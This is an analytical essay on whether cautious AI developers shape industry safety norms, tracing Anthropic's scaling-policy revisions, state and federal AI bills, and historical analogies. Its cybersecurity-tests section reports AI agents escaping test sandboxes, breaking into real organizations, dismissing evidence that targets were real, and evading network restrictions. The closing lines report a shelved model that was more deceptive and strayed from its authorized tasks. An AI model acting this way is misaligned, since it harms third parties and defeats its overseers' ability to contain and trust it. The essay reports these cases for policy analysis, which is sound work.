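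Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for these legal requirements. Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, complained that it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and does not restrict how Anthropic uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

The history of the state laws also suggests that company practice can limit what the law requires. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers' compliance. Legislators gave the audits in SB 53 a later start date, then removed them before the bill passed. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Each of these provisions went beyond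 what most companies were doing. Lobbying may explain some of this, but a cautious governor might also have preferred requirements that somebody had already tried.

Lawmakers who borrow company practices early can also borrow ones that don't work well. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. Five months after the bill became law, Anthropic reported that its own thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

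Reuters reported on December 3 that the six signatories of the voluntary White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord may have spread part of Anthropic's practice on outside evaluators to companies that hadn't adopted it. How far it did so depends on standards that nobody has published yet.

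Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI by December 4. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

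The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This resembles Anthropic's pledge, except that the company wouldn't choose its evaluators. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. No company had adopted anything like that limit, so if it became law, it would show that the law can require more than companies already do.

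### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of seeking it. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes his argument that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and freely downloadable models. Sacks also predicts that a federal regulator would cause long waits for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

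Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. That is a fair description of SB 53, whose main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kahn adds that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, though he accepts that large chains probably find compliance easier.

Western manufacturers had the same worry about the boiler code, fearing that a national code would let Eastern companies take over the market. But according to Cook, California's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after the state adopted the code than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. Wartime demand may have helped. Sacks's objection would be stronger against compulsory testing before release, because a test costs a small company as much as a large one.

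Calvin worries about almost the opposite, that Anthropic's influence will make the law too weak. In 2026 the company shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought it also set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz found good provisions in the draft but wasn't sure passing it would be better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

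AI companies want a single federal law for much the same reason that boiler manufacturers wanted a single code. But the manufacturers got theirs by persuading one state after another to adopt it, and each state could still add its own rules. A federal law that overrides state laws takes away that option, so the quality of the federal law matters more.

Anthropic's main defense is that it has supported rules that hurt it. Amodei wrote to Calvin that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53 when this was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version. It also supported the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. But these laws mostly require what Anthropic was already doing, so its sacrifice was more political than financial. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at the $65 billion annual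 revenue rate that Kahn reported in August.

Amodei's later proposals would be much more burdensome for companies. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The Commerce Department had already made Anthropic suspend one of its models, so the company knew how much such a power could hurt it. Supporting that power is better evidence of sincerity than supporting SB 53, unless the bar for using it is as high as Calvin says it was in the draft bill.

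The historical evidence doesn't settle which concern is right. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2005) investigated whether large American employers subverted workplace safety laws between 1869 and 1930, and found that the answer varied by industry.

### When the regulator goes first

Governments can set safety standards without waiting for companies. The French government imposed them on high-pressure steam engines in the 1820s, soon after the engines arrived from Britain. Fressoz explains in *Political economy of safety standards* that France's Academy of Sciences wrote the standards and its mining administration supervised them, while Britain relied on manufacturers to regulate themselves. France could act early because the state had its own experts.

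A regulator that goes first can also influence companies abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the EU's version of this the Brussels effect. Companies want to sell in Europe, and they often find it cheaper to build one product that meets Europe's strict rules than a separate version for everyone else. For example, the EU required new phones to use USB-C charging ports from the end of 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023.

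Bradford argues that the effect is strong only if companies can't easily treat Europe separately. Developers usually train a model once for the whole world, so a European rule about training or testing is likely to affect the model that everyone uses. But they can still choose which countries to release it in. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, blaming unclear regulation. It later refused to sign the Code of Practice.

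Even in Europe, companies influenced the content of the rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some later, and the experts who drafted the Code of Practice could draw on frameworks that companies had already published. The idea for such frameworks, however, came from METR, which does not sell models.

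## When early use provokes a norm against it

A first mover can also shape norms by horrifying people. Others then forbid what it did, or allow it only under new conditions. If careless use regularly leads to strict rules, a careful company may contribute less to safety norms by moving first than advocates of going first suppose.

What people forbid depends on what shocked them. After an accident, they ask how to build or test the technology better, while after a deliberate act they object to the purpose it served. In cases of misuse, an outsider turns somebody else's product to harmful ends. In 1982, for example, someone in the Chicago area put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and killed seven people. Less than two months later, US regulators required tamper-resistant packaging but left the drug itself alone.

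### The atomic bombings

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States also held back against countries that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and Iraq. She thinks American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as morally different from other weapons, and to expect that using them would make their country an outcast.

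The norm against using nuclear weapons took years to form. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman forbade the military to drop another atomic bomb without his approval, and told his cabinet that he disliked killing "all those kids". But 85% of Americans approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll that month. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using atomic weapons.

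Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the norm to antinuclear campaigners and to governments that had no bombs. The United States, whose use of the bomb had helped provoke the norm, resisted it for part of the 1950s. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was far more powerful than its designers expected, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The accident helped the norm's supporters, and the protests that followed added to the pressure for the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests.

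The American public may not hold the norm against using nuclear weapons very firmly. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran that resembled the war with Japan in 1945. Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, and a US invasion has stalled. The president can continue the ground war, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the bomb. When the researchers raised the civilian deaths to 2 million, about 48% still preferred it.

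The type of weapon made some difference, since about two-thirds favored the attack when conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000 people. Answering a survey is also very different from ordering an attack, and Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about leaders, who might respect the norm even if voters don't. But the experiment suggests that the public might not object if a president decided to break the norm in such a war.

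The norm also covers only the use of nuclear weapons. It didn't stop governments from building them, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Fertility clinics could already wash a father's sperm to keep him from passing on the virus, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown genetic risks for little benefit.

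He Jiankui had hoped to set a norm himself. He told the Associated Press that he felt a strong responsibility to "make it an example" as well as a first. That same week, a journal published ethical principles for embryo editing that he and his colleagues had drafted, but it later retracted them.

Within days, more than 120 Chinese researchers signed a letter calling the experiment crazy. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited babies. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a pause in recombinant DNA research.

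A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that December. It convicted him of practicing medicine illegally, because China had no specific law against what he had done. A year later China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

The response to the birth of gene-edited babies was much faster than the response to Hiroshima, partly because scientists had already agreed on what was off limits. Chinese health rules from 2003 prohibited this kind of experiment, and an international summit had called it irresponsible in 2015. The shock led China to replace a weakly enforced rule with a criminal law. The experiment was also easy to condemn because hardly anyone had money invested in gene-edited babies at the time. By 2025 no other scientist had reported such a birth, but American startups had begun raising money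 for research on editing embryos.

### The de Havilland Comet

In May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. In January 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, and de Havilland made dozens of changes to address possible causes without knowing the real one. Flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

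To find the cause, British government engineers put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure, as happens on every flight. The metal split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland's own test section had survived about 18,000 cycles, but the company had earlier put that section under much higher pressure. This had strengthened the metal where cracks would otherwise have started, so the test gave the company false confidence.

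After the investigation into the Comet crashes, manufacturers began testing complete airframes for metal fatigue and designing them so that a single crack wouldn't destroy the aircraft. Boeing and Douglas could use these lessons for free. A redesigned Comet began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, the same month as the much larger Boeing 707. De Havilland built just over 100 Comets, while Boeing built about 1,000 707s. The crashes partly explain this difference, but the original Comet also carried only about 40 passengers and couldn't cross the Atlantic without stopping.

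The crashes changed how manufacturers tested jets, but hardly anyone concluded that airlines shouldn't fly them. The deliberate acts at Hiroshima and in Shenzhen, by contrast, led people to condemn the acts themselves.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

AI developers test whether a model can break into computers by giving it a fictional target inside a supposedly sealed environment. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI took about a week to detect the attack, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*.

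OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in tests built by an outside firm, which had left the internet connection open by mistake.

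The same firm, Irregular, also tested models for OpenAI, Google and Meta. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that models from all four developers escaped the sandbox through the same flaws. Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies that shared names with fictional ones in the tests. Google told the companies but not the public, on the grounds that its safety measures had worked, since the model stopped once it identified the targets as real. The Wall Street Journal made this public in September.

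At first, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that its models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer evidence that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

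The change of diagnosis affects what kind of norm follows. Developers can close an open internet connection if that is the fault, but if models will knowingly risk harming strangers to finish a task, developers also have to change how they train the models, and may need more time to do so. Anthropic now cites the incidents as a reason to slow the whole field down.

### What the developers changed

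OpenAI made the most drastic changes. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company also isolated risky work more strictly and monitored much more of it. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

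These measures left a fault uncorrected, as the first changes to the Comet had. On September 20 a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, this time until October 1.

During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

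In October OpenAI announced that its frontier models no longer had live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models instead practice on stored copies of web pages. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), OpenAI said it had set teams of agents to look for ways out of this offline environment. The agents found no easy route to the internet that would escape OpenAI's monitors, but they did find previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI used to strengthen its defenses. By November OpenAI could also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

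Anthropic adopted similar rules, but its restriction on live internet access covers testing, whereas OpenAI's ban covers training. Anthropic first paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It then asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default. On October 9 it restricted live internet access across its own evaluations after finding further, milder incidents, some involving government websites, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports.

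Google's public response was more limited. It said it had worked with its testing partner to change the partner's procedures. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has supported common standards for reporting serious incidents, which would make it harder for any developer to keep such an incident private.

OpenAI has complained that it had to pause without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic did delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents.

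Companies still responded faster to the shock than they usually do to a rival's example. Anthropic began its search in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. But the developers had used the same testing firm and found the same kind of problem in their own models, so they had reasons to act regardless of what a rival did. The new rules also restrict how companies train and test models without stopping them from building more powerful ones. After both companies had paused some of their work, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping."

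### The warning-shot argument

People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an accident frightening enough to make companies and governments act, but small enough to leave them time to do so. The physicist Edward Teller made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in July 1945, when he wrote to his colleague Leo Szilard that the world had to learn what the bomb could do, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for this purpose.

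An example with invented numbers shows why warning shots weaken the case for a careful company going first. Suppose that 40% of developers adopt a precaution if a careful leader sets an example, 90% adopt it after a frightening accident, and 10% adopt it if neither happens. If a careless leader has a probability p of causing such an accident, the share of developers that can be expected to adopt the precaution is

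0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

This is higher than 40% whenever p is above 0.375. A careless first mover could then produce stricter norms than a careful one, though it would deserve no credit for them.

The calculation leaves out the victims and oversimplifies who causes accidents. Anthropic considers itself a careful developer, and its models broke into real systems too. A careless follower can also have an accident while a careful company leads. The shock then comes anyway, and the leader's own example adds less.

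A careful company could still influence what happens after a shock, because frightened people need to know what safety measures to require. De Havilland's rivals learned from the water-tank test, and AI developers can learn from each other's methods for isolating a model. But a company can develop such methods without being first.

Warning shots don't reliably lead to safety norms, however. Steamboat boilers had been exploding for decades before Congress passed a law strict enough to help. People also can't respond to an accident they never hear about, and the public knew nothing about Gemini's break-ins for months.

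Irreversible harms are the most serious objection. Investigators could recover the wreckage of a Comet and test another one, but if an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could write better rules afterwards. Waiting for a warning shot is safe only if a small failure comes before a catastrophic one. The incidents of 2026 are mildly encouraging because developers discovered dangerous behavior while they could still stop training and change their systems, but these incidents don't guarantee that the next failure will be small enough to learn from.

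Harms can also be too gradual to shock anyone, as happened with leaded gasoline. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while the government investigated, then resumed them in 1926 after a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban. The deaths drew attention to the danger of making the additive, but the larger harm came from small amounts of lead in the exhaust of millions of cars. The United States didn't completely ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996. If AI slowly made people worse at judging evidence, or dependent on systems they couldn't oversee, no single event might ever provoke a norm against it. A careful first mover could do more good in such cases, provided it noticed the harm before its product had spread the harm widely.

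## Whether first movers keep the norms they set

If a company drops its own safety rule as soon as the rule becomes expensive, its rivals have little reason to keep theirs. Its earlier influence also looks weaker, because the rivals may have copied a promise that nobody had yet needed to keep.

Anthropic has faced three pressures that can make it hard for a company to keep a safety norm it set. Competitors without the same rule may threaten to overtake the company, or a powerful customer may demand an exception. A threshold that seemed clear years in advance may also prove ambiguous once the company reaches it.

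### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it couldn't justify a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' dangerous models, because that reasoning could start a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety effort to avoid falling behind. It allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

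Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

By then Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI.

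| Version | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause and makes its strictest safeguards depend on competitors |
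| 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. But two of the changes came shortly before the rules would have mattered. Anthropic removed the promise about the next level's tests two months before it first activated its third level of safeguards, and it narrowed that level's security requirements in the same month as the activation.

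The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for a process in which an organization gradually accepts departures from its own standards. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

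AI developers could make the same mistake. If a company releases a model on a slightly weaker safety argument than the last one and nothing terrible happens, accepting a weaker argument next time becomes easier. Anthropic publishes its changes so outsiders can object to them, which is one protection NASA lacked.

### Version 3.0

The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But it made security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights a recommendation for the industry, and said it couldn't promise to follow that recommendation alone.

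Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Under the new policy, how much restraint Anthropic promises depends on its position in the race:

- If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
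- If every relevant competitor has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is what arguments for going first usually assume. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it hasn't promised to.

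The policy also provides a new argument for trying to lead, because the company has promised to use any clear lead for safety. But such a lead is hard to get. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

### What Anthropic thought had worked

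When Anthropic published the new policy, it also published an assessment of the old one, which it judged had worked well as internal pressure. To meet its own requirements, the company had improved its classifiers, systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make a weapon. It had put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic also credited the old policy with encouraging rivals to publish frameworks, although much of that encouragement came from government summits.

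The policy was less successful at persuading others that a danger had arrived. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments and rivals the evidence and ask them to act. Because the thresholds were ambiguous, it had only a weak case for action. It supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

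Anthropic had also expected governments to help with safeguards too demanding for one company, but it found that the federal government put more emphasis on competitiveness and growth. The research organization RAND had concluded that its highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, wasn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

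### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, led the rewrite at Anthropic. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more candid than the official announcement.

Karnofsky argues that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to meet security requirements that he thinks it couldn't have met without stopping for years. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. He wants the people who assess risk to be able to report that it is high without automatically shutting down the company.

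He also thinks that Anthropic would probably achieve little by pausing alone, because some competitors would see an opportunity and, in the current political climate, the company would look alarmist. In his view, a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that still has a good chance of winning, just as a draw offer is more credible from a chess player in a strong position.

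Karnofsky doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so he prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal, which was to find ways around the company's own biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. That is encouraging, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

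Karnofsky has been fairly consistent about revising commitments. Before he joined Anthropic, he compared them in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves. But unlike customers, who can stop using a product that gets worse, the public can't opt out of the risks from a model whose developer has weakened its safeguards.

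### The charge of broken trust

Many critics were angrier about how Anthropic had presented its promise than about its reasons for dropping it. Some said employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had chosen careers partly because of it. These critics argued that a company that can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it seems unwise has only stated an intention.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and since 2024 the policy had included the exception for careless rivals, though in a footnote. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky also wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

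Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, partly because a pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, but they later came to view it more favorably. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and eventually used its exception, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk its models added. They preferred that Anthropic openly drop the promise and publish more information. Anthropic now issues regular Risk Reports that explain why it decided to proceed. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks.

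It was more honest for Anthropic to admit in advance that it might not pause than to wait until it had to decide. But the admission also damages its argument for going first. The company asked rivals to follow its example, and its best-known example was a promise that lasted about two and a half years. That record is relevant to how much others can rely on Anthropic's next promise.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. That hasn't clearly happened. OpenAI made its release rules stricter later in 2026, but only after its models had broken into another company's servers, so we can't infer much from its decision about how rivals respond when a leader weakens its commitments.

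### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also said the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

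Anthropic had introduced its own exception six months earlier. Other companies can copy a leader's exceptions as easily as its safeguards, but it's unclear whether OpenAI copied this one, since METR had suggested such clauses when it proposed these policies in 2023.

These clauses have a sensible purpose. If a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere, a careful company that withholds it may lose a lot of business while protecting almost nobody. But several developers can reason this way at once, and then, as Stelling and colleagues warned, all their standards can fall together.

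Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers' models each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each company considers a new model acceptable if it is no more than 10% riskier than its rival's latest one. If they take turns using the full allowance, the risk from the newest model after eight releases is

1% × 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1%

The risk has more than doubled, although neither company has broken its rule. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival would prevent this particular spiral. But it would still let OpenAI's safeguards fall to just above that rival's, so the least careful developer could set the standard.

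### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed that list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI as a reason and said democracies should lead in AI. They wrote that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

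Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but these promises are much more flexible than a ban. The pledge that employees had won lasted almost seven years, during which military work became more attractive and several of Google's rivals moved into it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A year later, Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits on military use. In July 2025 it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already in use on classified networks. The Pentagon then asked its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic was willing to support most military work, but not mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

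Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could turn scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow. This objection is reasonable, because voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for its army but have no such power over Anthropic.

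In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline. Anthropic refused to comply, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. This threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors as well as its government contracts.

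Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

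Rivals gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow any lawful use. Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits, but its contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied on existing law, Pentagon policy and OpenAI's technical safeguards to enforce the limits. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

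Anthropic therefore kept its rule even though doing so hurt it considerably, but its refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from finding other suppliers. OpenAI, however, felt it had to say that it shared the limits, and then tightened its contract. As with outside evaluators, OpenAI's public statements matched Anthropic's more closely than its contract terms did. Employees of OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

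According to Mowshowitz, Amodei cites the clash as evidence that Anthropic makes choices for its mission that harm the company. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices Amodei lists did harm it, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Anthropic may have found these limits easier to keep than its promise to pause because they were more specific. Everyone could see whether it had signed a contract without them, but the promise to pause depended on deciding when a model had become dangerous enough, and nobody could say exactly when that was.

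### Reaching an ambiguous threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, which concerns AI speeding up its own development. A company meets it if, among other conditions, its AI progresses at twice the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together multiply the effective scale of its models by 9 in a normal year. At twice that rate, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), which is two normal years of progress in one.

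Anthropic had revised the definition twice that year. In April it made clear that overall progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI helped a great deal but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. These revisions fit the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of runaway improvement, but they also made the threshold harder to meet just as Anthropic was approaching it.

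METR then examined the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But the estimated speedup ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, with the threshold near the middle. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

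Outsiders can't easily check whether first movers keep the norms they set. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets.

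On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold on its own. Anthropic made the cautious choice by declaring the threshold met before any single model had clearly crossed it.

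It also required less of Anthropic than it would have a year before. Under the old policy, a similar threshold called for security against state-backed thieves, and without that security Anthropic would have had to pause unless it used its exception for careless rivals. The new policy mainly requires security projects, monitoring, public reports and outside review. This partly supports Karnofsky's prediction that the company would be more honest about its models if honesty didn't trigger a shutdown. It also supports his critics, because Anthropic removed the promise to pause less than nine months before it might have applied.

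### Restraint without a binding promise

Developers have still held back when no rival forced them to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

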